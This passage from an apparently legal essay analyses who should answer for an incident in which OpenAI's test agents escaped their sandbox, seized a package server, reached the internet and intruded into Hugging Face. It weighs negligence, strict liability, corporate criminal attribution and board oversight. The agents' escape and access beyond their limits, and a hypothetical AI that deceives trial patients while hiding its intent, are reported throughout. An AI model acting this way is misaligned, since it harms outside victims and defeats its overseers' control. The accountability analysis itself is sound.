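| At-risk behaviour | Usually negligence | Partial | A person may see the risk and wrongly think it justified. A court can disagree and find recklessness. |
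| Reckless behaviour | Recklessness | Good | Marx would punish it even if no harm followed, while many legal claims require harm. |
| Sabotage | Purpose or knowledge | Good | The person intends the harm or is practically certain of it. |
| Normalised deviance | Unsettled, often negligence | **Poor** | Staff know about the anomaly but have stopped seeing it as dangerous. |

Routine violations are also very common. Marx reports that more than half of maintenance mishaps at one US airline involved a knowing breach of company policy. Most of these breaches had become normal practice, and the staff did not realise how much they were adding to the risk. An investigator who treated every deliberate breach as reckless would therefore judge much of an ordinary workforce to be reckless.

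### Four decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI's published account is detailed enough for a provisional classification of four decisions, but in each case one missing fact could change the result.

OpenAI's first decision was to deliberately give many research workloads the same login to the package server. In June the agents used that login as a starting point for gaining administrator access. Sharing the login was probably a mistake, and a blameless one if comparable engineers would have set up the server the same way. We don't know whether OpenAI's own security rules required separate logins. If they did, and the staff knew it, this was a routine violation. If someone had asked for separate logins on safety grounds and a manager had said no in order to save money, the refusal would resemble the ferry company's decision about the warning lights, and might be reckless.

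The team that saw the message board in use in late May apparently never told the leaders who handled the July incident. This was most likely a mistake, in that the team thought what it saw was minor. If someone meant to report it and forgot, it was a lapse. To settle which it was, we would need to know what the team was supposed to do with such a sighting and whether it had seen similar ones before. If there was a clear duty to report that people usually ignored, this was a routine violation. If the team had stopped regarding escapes as worth reporting, it was normalised deviance. The delay did harm in any case, because while the earlier board and the internet access were still open, OpenAI trained the agents that found a way to rebuild the board in July.

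The advice on 27 June to let the ExploitGym run continue was deliberate. However, OpenAI reports finding evidence of the administrator-level takeover only in July, so the on-call staff probably did not know that it had begun the day before. If so, the advice was a mistake, and the system they worked in may have induced it. In September, after all the publicity, OpenAI's staff were still unsure whether to stop a run in which a model had escaped, so their instructions in June were probably no clearer. An investigator would need to know whether any written rule said when to stop a run. If one did, and it plainly applied, ignoring it could be a reckless violation.

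The decision to resume testing on 7 July best fits Marx's description of at-risk behaviour, as a shortcut that staff apparently believed the repairs had made safe. It is still unclear whether anyone who approved the restart doubted the repairs or had heard an objection to restarting. If so, the decision was closer to recklessness. If investigators had wrongly told the person who approved it that their work was complete, it was a mistake. California alleges that OpenAI's own policy called for continuous monitoring. If that policy covered these tests, knowingly running them without monitors was a violation, whatever staff believed about the repairs.

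The restart also somewhat resembles a shuttle launch, in that an anomaly was followed by a fix and another attempt. But NASA's standards slipped over years, whereas OpenAI had seen only a few warning signs, spread across different teams, in about six weeks. California says OpenAI has admitted more than 80 losses of control. If many of them happened before July and staff knew about them, it is more plausible that people at OpenAI had come to regard escapes as routine. That history would make negligence easier to prove, but it would also help the people who approved the restart defend against a charge of recklessness, because they could say they had honestly stopped seeing the danger.

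### Who draws the line

Safety researcher Sidney Dekker distrusts such classifications. Dekker's *A Just Culture in Your Organization* warns that sorting other people's behaviour by assumptions about their intentions and choices is "only apparently simple". In Dekker's view, whether an act counts as an error or as reckless depends on who has the authority to label it. OpenAI has an interest in calling the restart a mistake, and a prosecutor might have an interest in calling it reckless, even if they agree about everything that happened.

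Marx's own evidence gives this objection some support. When his firm surveyed hospital staff about a failure to wash hands, their views of accountability differed radically depending on whether the person was a doctor or a nurse. Marx also accepts that the local culture determines what counts as reckless. If a hospital announces that it will not tolerate a shortcut and then tolerates it, taking that shortcut goes back to being at-risk behaviour rather than reckless behaviour. A laboratory could therefore excuse its staff by never enforcing its rules.

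Reason replies that organisations cannot avoid drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Employees would not take a blanket amnesty seriously, because they know which of their colleagues habitually take dangerous risks. An organisation needs principles that people have agreed on beforehand, with a person's peers helping to apply them. This is a good answer where how an act is classed depends on a fact that someone can check, such as whether OpenAI had a rule on shared logins or whether anyone objected to the restart, because such facts do not depend on who is asking.

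It is a weaker answer for the substitution test, because the result depends on who counts as a peer. OpenAI's engineers might all say they would have resumed testing, but if the company had drifted, their agreement would show only that they had drifted together. Learned Hand refused to let the tugboat industry set its own standard of care for much the same reason. Engineers who contain dangerous viruses or run nuclear plants might give a different answer, but they know less about AI systems and may be used to much slower work. An investigator could reduce the problem by choosing a panel from several laboratories and other hazardous industries, and naming its members before anyone has seen the evidence.

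## The view that state of mind should not decide the matter

Whether OpenAI's restart was reckless depends on what a few people thought on 7 July, and outsiders may never find out. Some lawyers argue that the answer should not affect who pays, because anyone who runs a dangerous activity should pay for the harm it causes. Accident investigators leave the question aside because, in their experience, looking for someone to blame makes the next accident harder to prevent.

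### Paying for an escape regardless of care

UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares the Hugging Face intrusion with *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s. Rylands had a reservoir built to supply his cotton mill. The digging uncovered five blocked mineshafts, but nobody realised they were badly filled and led to the mine of his neighbour, Fletcher. Water broke through twice, and Fletcher closed the mine. The House of Lords made Rylands pay although he had not known that the shafts led there.

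OpenAI was in a somewhat similar position on 7 July, because it had blocked one way through its package server and did not know about another. But English courts have since confined the rule to escapes from land. They also require the type of harm to have been foreseeable, though the way it came about need not have been. UK Human Rights Blog doubts that judges would create a new form of strict liability for AI while negligence can deal with most of the reported incidents.

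American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), such an activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Driving fails the second condition because almost everybody does it. The older Restatement (Second) treated common usage as only one of six factors.

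The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, belongs in this category. His *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) compares developing it to keeping a pet tiger, whose owner is liable for a bite even after taking reasonable precautions. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) also favours strict liability, because AI developers admit they do not know what their systems can do.

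Only a handful of companies can currently train such models, so common usage is not yet much of an obstacle. The condition about reasonable care is harder to meet, especially given the evidence that OpenAI was careless. If OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion by cutting the agents off from the package server, as it did on 20 July, then the tests may not have been so dangerous when done with reasonable care. The 20 September incident fits the argument better because OpenAI was taking more care by then, but even that escape was probably avoidable.

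The harm to Hugging Face, data theft, also fits the doctrine poorly. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, applies the doctrine to the OpenAI breaches but concedes that courts have traditionally used it for injuries and property damage. Porcaro thinks courts might extend it to data theft, or state legislatures could act.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a law for legislatures to adopt. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable only for catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The intrusion into Hugging Face did far less harm than any of these, so its victim would still have to prove fault.

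### What the victim would not have to prove

To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to identify a precaution that OpenAI didn't take, and show that a reasonable developer would have taken it and that it would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI holds most of the evidence. As the Future of Life Institute puts it, "Victims can't prove what they can't see." Under strict liability, Hugging Face would need to prove only that OpenAI's models broke in and what that cost. OpenAI has admitted the break-in, and Hugging Face has its own records of the cost.

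Weil also thinks that negligence is too narrow a test. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court might ask whether OpenAI repaired the package server properly, but not whether it should have been running hacking tests on that model at all. A developer that pays for all the harm has to consider whether the activity itself is worth the risk.

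In the invented laboratory, the precaution costs $200,000 and prevents an expected loss of $1 million. A laboratory that knows it will pay for any escape saves money by buying the precaution, so a court does not need to find out whether the manager read the memo. But the scheme treats harm as a cost of doing business. The company would pay the same $50 million whether its manager never thought of an escape or knowingly risked other people's computers.

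### Damages for what nearly happened

Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for. Weil therefore wants courts to add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked something much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system recruits patients for a drug trial by manipulating them, and some suffer side effects and sue. The system's behavior shows that it will deceive people to finish a task, and a shrewder system might have hidden this until it could do far more damage.

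How well this works depends on how often such warnings come. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a court could charge each one a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost, which would cover a disaster of up to $10 trillion. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, the same method would cover a disaster of up to $100 billion. Weil accepts that liability would then do little about the most extreme risks.

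Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference, whereas Weil would base them on the size of the risk. Courts also usually cap them at about nine times the compensation, which would limit the award after a near miss because the actual harm was limited. If Hugging Face's losses came to $5 million, the cap would be $45 million, unless a court also counted the harm that might have followed. That harm would be hard to estimate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for clues about a scorer, and it is unclear how likely similar agents would be to attack a hospital.

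If courts adopted the proposal, punitive damages would no longer show that a company had knowingly taken a risk, because a careful laboratory and a reckless one that created the same risk would owe the same amount.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

In 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung described tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should come first because it deals directly with the main problem. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence at length, with qualifications, as the main doctrine within tort law.

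A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its models do but receives only some of the benefit, so it may withhold useful features, such as advice on safe doses of a medicine. This is a strong argument against strict liability for products on sale, but it is weaker for containment failures because nobody benefits when a model escapes. People do benefit from tests that risk an escape, and a developer that had to pay for every escape might run fewer of them. It would then risk paying for harm from problems those tests would have caught.

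Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence is broader than Weil says. In an English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if cricket there created a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". By the same reasoning, a court could find that OpenAI should not have resumed its tests until it understood how the agents had taken over the server.

To ease the problem of proof, Ramakrishnan would let a victim reach a jury just by showing that the model malfunctioned, for instance by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The break-in at Hugging Face would easily qualify. A bolder version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. The EU has moved in this direction for products, including AI, that go on the market after 9 December 2026. According to UK Human Rights Blog, a defendant facing a plausible claim must disclose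 relevant evidence, and if it refuses, a court can presume what the claimant needs to prove. But those rules protect consumers, so a company like Hugging Face could not use them.

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability works badly when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three levels of safety. The first three columns below give the example's figures. The totals add the price of each level to the expected loss, assuming the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion.

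| Level of safety | Price | Chance of disaster | Developer's total under strict liability | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the developer does best with the basic level, which is the worst for everyone else. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence helps because a developer that takes more care is more likely to owe nothing. On these figures, it helps only if the court is lenient. If the court accepts the advanced level as reasonable care, the developer spends $50 million and owes nothing, which is less than the $60 million it can expect to lose with the basic level. But under Hand's formula, reasonable care means the comprehensive level, because the extra $150 million it costs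 prevents $800 million of expected harm. If the court insists on that level, the developer is better off buying the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Neither rule is enough for disasters of this size, and Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or independent experts must check safety beforehand.

The choice of rule also affects whether companies look for their own failures. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records, found three incidents it had not known about, and told the victims. Those victims would still have to prove that Anthropic was careless under negligence, whereas under strict liability each discovery would come close to an admission that Anthropic owed them money. Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to make companies more reluctant to gather evidence that their systems cause harm. Negligence, however, makes them reluctant to gather evidence that they knew of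 a risk.

A victim who has to prove fault has a reason to find out what people inside the company said to one another. In several lawsuits over the deaths of ChatGPT users, for example, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing, and some allege that it overruled its own safety staff. If victims could collect damages without proving fault, some would not look for such evidence, and proof that a company knowingly accepted a risk might never come out. Others would still have a reason to look if punitive damages continued to require recklessness.

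Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, adds that a rule for all AI would treat an AI-enabled treadmill like an AI demolition robot. This objection is weak against Weil, whose proposal is about frontier models. Henderson also objects that no theory of tort justifies a separate system for harms done by AI, which is a stronger objection to a rule based on the technology than to one based on the danger.

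The most awkward problem for negligence is one of the gaps Ramakrishnan lists. Suppose a model repeatedly enters a company's database and damages nothing, but the company spends heavily to investigate and protect itself. Existing tort law offers no remedy, so a court would have to create a new duty of care, perhaps by borrowing from the federal hacking statute. Some of Hugging Face's costs were of this kind. A strict-liability rule confined to physical harm would not cover them either.

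### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Civil claims also need a victim who wants to sue. Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) notes that Hugging Face instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which made commercial sense for a smaller company. A prosecutor would not depend on the victim but would need a suitable offence. English law has much the same gap as American law. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that the basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain unauthorised access.

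Slabe would fill the gap with an offence modelled on UK laws against corporate bribery and fraud. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business. Section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 makes a large organisation similarly guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit. The prosecution does not have to show that any director knew. The company can avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate" procedures to prevent bribery or "reasonable" ones to prevent fraud.

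Suppose a sales agent bribes an official to win a contract, and the prosecution proves the bribe and its purpose. The company might then show that it vetted its agents, trained them and checked unusual payments, and that this agent got round the checks. If the jury accepts that, it must acquit. If the company had only a written policy that nobody followed, the jury should convict, even if the directors knew nothing about the bribe.

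For these offences, the prosecution need not prove the company's guilty mind but must still prove the agent's, because the agent must have committed bribery or fraud. The law recognises no state of mind in an AI system, so Slabe replaces the agent's crime with harm. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include use inside the company, so it would cover a test like OpenAI's. The company could then defend itself by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability, because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express.

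OpenAI would have to explain to a court why it ran the tests without its monitors and why it thought the repairs were enough. Because OpenAI would bear the burden of proof, a jury that could not tell whether the precautions were reasonable would have to convict, even though the same doubt would require an acquittal for an ordinary crime. That is harsh, but OpenAI is best able to produce the evidence.

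The offence would not distinguish a laboratory that acted honestly but had poor procedures from one whose chief executive read a warning and went ahead. A judge could fine the second laboratory more heavily, but only with evidence that the executive knew of the risk, which the prosecution would not have needed to collect for a conviction. A legislature that wanted to punish people more severely for knowingly accepting a risk would need to add a separate offence of recklessness.

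### Investigating without blame

International aviation law separates finding the causes of an accident from assigning blame. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Under the Annex, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability, though courts can still do that in separate proceedings. Witnesses have good reason to say less if they expect a prosecutor to read their statements. The Annex also restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings outside the investigation, unless the authorities decide that the need for disclosure outweighs the damage to future investigations.

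In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and has no power to punish anyone. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), keeps the Board's own report, including its conclusions about the cause, out of civil suits for damages over the accident. Lawyers can still use the factual reports that investigators write. The statute does not mention criminal cases.

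The inquiry into the collision over the Potomac River shows how much investigators can say about ignored warnings in such an inquiry. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) introduced the findings the Board was about to consider. She pointed to the design of the airspace and the limits of "see and avoid", the practice of relying on pilots to spot each other. The NTSB had warned about those limits for more than five decades. She also pointed to the failure of "entire organizations" to act on data they already had and to heed repeated recommendations.

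A prosecutor would find much of this useful, because an organisation that keeps receiving the same warning can hardly claim it was unaware of the danger. But Homendy did not say whether anyone had been negligent or reckless. In her view, human error in a complex system is a consequence of deeper failures, not a cause. She gave the example of an Amtrak train that hit a truck at a crossing in Missouri in 2022. The NTSB found that the crossing's design made approaching trains hard to see, and it did not blame the truck driver. The state went on to address 49 other crossings as well.

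An inquiry of this kind into OpenAI would ask why the agents shared a package server, why the monitors did not cover these tests, and why the people who handled the July incident never heard about the sighting in May. The answers would help other laboratories regardless of what anyone at OpenAI was thinking. The inquiry would also go further than the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, which left out the company's decisions. The NTSB examines what organisations decided and what warnings they had, although it declines to assign blame.

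Homendy's view of human error is most convincing for pilots and drivers, who work within systems that other people designed. The people who approved OpenAI's restart had more control, since they could have delayed the tests or ordered more safeguards. If one of them knew that the agents might reach other companies and went ahead anyway, the company's culture may well help explain the decision. But the company would still have to decide whether to let that person approve the next test, and an inquiry that treats every decision as a symptom does little to inform that choice.

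Suppose an engineer tells investigators that a manager had heard the repairs might fail and resumed testing anyway. That statement could turn a case of negligence into one of recklessness. Annex 13 would normally keep it out of court. The United States withholds less, because the NTSB publishes much of its evidence. Its public file on the Potomac collision has more than 19,000 pages and includes testimony from a hearing. A prosecutor could start from a file like that, but the engineer might have spoken less freely knowing the statement would be published.

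## Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Even if everyone at OpenAI spoke freely to investigators, they could only describe what individuals knew. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company "knew in late May" that its models were getting onto the internet. OpenAI's account is narrower. According to the company, one team saw disallowed access in May, on-call staff dealt with an alert in June, and the leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp what the earlier signs meant. Whether OpenAI knew of the danger therefore depends on whose knowledge the law treats as the company's, and legal systems differ on this.

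### One employee's state of mind

The usual rule in US federal criminal law is *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". A company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), when it upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that one of its managers had arranged. The rule applies whatever the employee's rank and, as Slabe points out, however good the company's precautions were.

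Under this rule, it is no defence that OpenAI's leaders failed to understand the warnings. If one of the on-call staff realised on 27 June that the agents might reach other companies' computers, and without good reason advised letting the run continue, that person's recklessness would be OpenAI's. But a single employee must have the whole guilty state of mind. The May team knew about the internet access but, as far as is publicly known, had no part in the restart. The July leaders saw the server takeover but may never have heard about the internet access. If nobody both appreciated the danger to outsiders and went ahead, a court has no employee's recklessness to attribute to the company.

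An employee's rank matters more under some other American rules. Under the Model Penal Code, a company is liable for most serious offences only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised or recklessly tolerated the crime. In California, a company owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault or knowingly approved the conduct. What the leaders knew in July therefore matters much more to a claim for punitive damages than to a federal charge.

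### Adding the fragments together

The leading authority for treating the combined knowledge of different employees as the company's is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). US banks must report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough cashed several checks at once with a single teller, each for less than $10,000 but together worth more. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena in 1985. A jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers who stood trial with him.

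Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, the trial judge told jurors that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this amounted to convicting it for poor internal communication. The appeals court answered that large companies divide both work and knowledge among their employees, so they cannot claim innocence on the ground that no single employee understood the whole.

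If we add up what its staff knew, OpenAI knew a great deal before the restart. The May team knew that agents had reached the internet. The June responders knew, if OpenAI has described their findings accurately, that agents were using the package server to move through the network. The July responders knew that agents had taken the server over. The July leaders may have missed that agents in control of the server could get from it to other people's computers, but these facts together cover that point.

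However, the bank's crime required wilfulness as well as knowledge, and the judge did not let jurors establish wilfulness by combining different employees' states of mind. They had to find either one employee who wilfully failed to file a report or "flagrant organizational indifference" to the duty. They had evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once skipped the report because McDonough was a good customer. The case is therefore a weaker precedent for convicting a company whose employees were all innocent than its reputation suggests.

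Other courts have refused to combine what different employees knew when the question is guilty intent. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington overturned a verdict under the False Claims Act because the trial judge had let jurors combine pieces of innocent knowledge from employees who might never have spoken to one another. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), the appeals court in New Orleans looked for an individual official who had made or approved a misleading statement with the required state of mind. Both were civil cases, but their reasoning applies at least as strongly to a criminal charge.

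For recklessness, the refusal seems right. Facts can be added together, but nobody can consciously disregard a risk without having it in mind when deciding. A prosecutor who relied on the *Bank of New England* case would do better to argue organisational indifference, which jurors there judged by how the bank had informed its staff, checked on them and responded to warnings. The May sighting that never reached the July leaders would support such an argument against OpenAI, though the repairs of 5 and 6 July would weaken it. The First Circuit also let jurors consider the bank's behaviour after the offences, when it still did very little. OpenAI would compare well there, because it told Hugging Face and the public promptly once it had connected the two incidents.

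### Directors and senior managers in English law

Under the older English rule, what anybody on call knew would hardly matter. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price. When the reduced packs ran out, an assistant put full-price ones on the shelf, and the manager failed to notice. A customer had to pay the full price, and the local inspector prosecuted Tesco. The company could defend itself by showing that it had taken proper care and that the fault was "another person's". The House of Lords held that the shop manager was another person, because he was not part of the company's "directing mind and will". According to the law firm HSF Kramer, that phrase typically meant board-level directors or people with ultimate control. The rule favours large companies because their directors are furthest from the work.

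Parliament has now added a much wider rule. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, an organisation is guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how the organisation runs all or a substantial part of its activities, or who manages those activities (Withers, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*). The definition does not depend on job title. A company cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures in place (Hargreaves, *Section 250*, 2026). The rule covers computer misuse (Dechert, *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026) and applies to certain companies based outside the UK (O'Melveny, *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026).

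Section 250 came into force on 29 June 2026, two days after OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the run continue and eight days before the restart. The on-call staff would probably not qualify as senior managers, since advising on one run is not managing a substantial part of a company. The leaders responsible for incident response and whoever ran the cyber evaluations might qualify. But a single senior manager must have committed the whole offence, including its mental element, so a prosecutor could not combine the May team's knowledge with a senior manager's decision in July. The basic English hacking offence also requires intent. If senior managers never hear the bad news, section 250 adds little to the old rule.

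### Fault in a company's culture

Australia's federal Criminal Code comes closer to locating fault in the organisation. Under section 12.3, a company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it authorised or permitted the offence, even tacitly. Prosecutors can prove this by showing that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that it failed to maintain a culture requiring compliance. They can rely on the culture of the part of the company where the activity took place, so the habits of a single research group could be enough. A court can also consider whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably expected a senior person to approve.

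Lawyers disagree about whether a company's culture can supply the fault when no individual has it. Eric Colvin, a law professor, argues that it can. The Australian Attorney-General's Department takes the opposite view in its guide for practitioners, *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*. In its example, a crane driver kills a rigger at a construction company that neglects safety. The company could be guilty of manslaughter through negligence. But if a bad safety culture were also enough to establish intention, nothing would separate that manslaughter from murder. The department therefore concludes that some person, however junior, must have had the guilty state of mind.

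At OpenAI, the useful evidence would be how staff normally reacted when an agent left its sandbox. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's restructuring, reports that one OpenAI employee has said "related incidents have been happening for a while". If researchers usually kept runs going after such incidents and expected their managers to agree, an Australian prosecutor could argue that the company tolerated whatever offence followed. On the department's reading, the prosecutor would still need to show that one person was reckless. Under the culture rule that person would not have to be senior, but the prosecutor could not prove recklessness by combining what several employees each knew.

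For negligence, section 12.4 of the same Code solves both problems. A court can assess the company's conduct by adding together what any number of employees did, even if no individual employee was negligent. A failure to provide adequate systems for passing information to the right people counts as evidence of negligence. The information gap between the May team and the July leaders closely fits that description.

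Other countries have been slow to copy the Australian model. Australia's law reform commission (ALRC, 2020) reviewed it after the government raised concerns about its complexity. Bant and Faugno note in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality* that the Law Commission of England and Wales examined the model closely but left it out of the options it gave ministers.

### What directors have to find out

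Directors have a separate duty to make sure that warnings can reach them. In *Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to set up a reasonable system for learning whether the company complies with the law. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable only if they utterly failed to set up any such system, or had one and consciously failed to monitor it.

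The claim in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) met this high standard. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings about contamination for years, but the board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream.

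Containment is arguably critical to a company that trains models to break into computers. But OpenAI's board has a safety committee, so a shareholder could not easily claim that the directors had set up no oversight. The shareholder would have to show that the directors consciously ignored warnings, which is impossible if the warnings never reached them. Any damages would go to OpenAI rather than to Hugging Face, because shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf.

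The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI includes the powers of the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company. The committee oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models, has an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions, and can require safeguards up to halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the for-profit's board but can attend all its meetings. On safety and security issues, the for-profit's directors may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

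The agreement covers development, so the committee's remit seems to include the July tests, even though OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. The agreement's weak point is that it does not require staff to tell the committee or the board when a model escapes. Kolter is entitled to the information the for-profit's board regularly receives, and to anything else the board is told about AI safety and security. If only one team knew about the May sighting, Kolter would have heard nothing and OpenAI would still have complied with that clause.

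CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* had already reported in October 2025 that important questions about the safeguards remained unanswered. Not For Private Gain says it is not publicly known whether the committee heard about the earlier sandbox failures. All the committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. However, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models.

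After the intrusion, OpenAI said that the committee was overseeing the company's review of it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). That is awkward because the review should establish, among other things, what the committee itself had heard before the restart.

### Measuring what a company knows

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes replacing these attribution rules with a measurement. The idea is to treat a company's databases and AI tools as part of its memory, and to ask how quickly and reliably it could establish a given fact. Each procedure for finding out gets a score:

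score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + time needed ÷ reference time)

A company's knowledge of a fact is the highest score that any of its procedures can achieve. The company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold.

Suppose that on 6 July an OpenAI engineer could have searched the server's logs for internet access in two hours. The search would miss the evidence 5% of the time, and the engineer would misread the results 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the combined error rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%, which leaves an accuracy of 0.9025. With a reference time of 24 hours, the score is 0.9025 ÷ (1 + 2/24), or about 0.83, so OpenAI would count as knowing if the threshold is 0.8. A reference time of one hour lowers the score to 0.30, and OpenAI would no longer count as knowing, although nothing about the company has changed. Perrier says both the reference time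 and the threshold depend on the context, so a court would have to choose them, and its choice could decide the case.

Perrier then translates the legal states of mind into these terms. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to a laboratory.

| State of mind | What the company did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Ran a reliable check and got the answer | Staff searched the logs and found the internet access. |
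| Constructive knowledge (what it ought to have known) | Failed to run a cheap and reliable check | Nobody thought to search the logs. |
| Wilful blindness | Deliberately avoided a check that was almost free and almost certain | A manager told staff not to search the logs. |
| Recklessness | Relied on a procedure despite clear evidence that it was unreliable | Staff relied on a monitor that had missed most escapes in trials. |
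| Negligence | Lacked the systems to establish enough of the facts that mattered | The laboratory had no way to detect internet access. |

Perrier measures a whole company's negligence as the weighted share of important facts that it could have established. A laboratory that could establish four out of ten equally important facts would score 0.4. Under this scheme, the restart was reckless if OpenAI relied on its repairs despite clear evidence that they were inadequate, and negligent if it had no way to find out whether they were adequate.

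The distinction is useful, but Perrier does not keep to it. Perrier also suggests that using a high-stakes system with no validation at all could be reckless, but a company can skip validation without anyone having thought about it. More fundamentally, the score measures a company's ability to find something out, whereas recklessness requires someone to have consciously taken a risk. The proposal is also far from use in court. Perrier has tried it only in a toy simulation with two imaginary companies and 62 invented documents, set up to produce clearly different results.

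### The person nearest the accident

These doctrines are all ways to hold the company responsible, but in practice the blame may stop at the most junior person involved, as it did after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised how Uber assessed safety risks and supervised its drivers. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

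Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber, which reached a settlement with Herzberg's family. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes Vasquez as a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a badly designed system. People who passively monitor a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, so Uber had given her a job that people do badly. This does not excuse Vasquez, who chose to watch the show, but the lapse was predictable, and Uber was better placed than she was to plan for it.

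Nobody at OpenAI was watching the agents the way Vasquez was supposed to watch the road. The nearest equivalent is the on-call staff of 27 June, who made an identifiable decision that turned out badly. They probably had less information and less time than the people who approved the restart. Under a stricter rule adopted since then, OpenAI expects teams that receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This should stop escapes sooner, but it will also make it easy for investigators of the next escape to name someone who should have stopped the run, and they may not look beyond that person.

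### Whether ignorance pays

A company can still be negligent if warnings never reach its managers. But recklessness carries heavier consequences and usually depends on what somebody knew, so the company may be better off if its managers don't hear the warnings.

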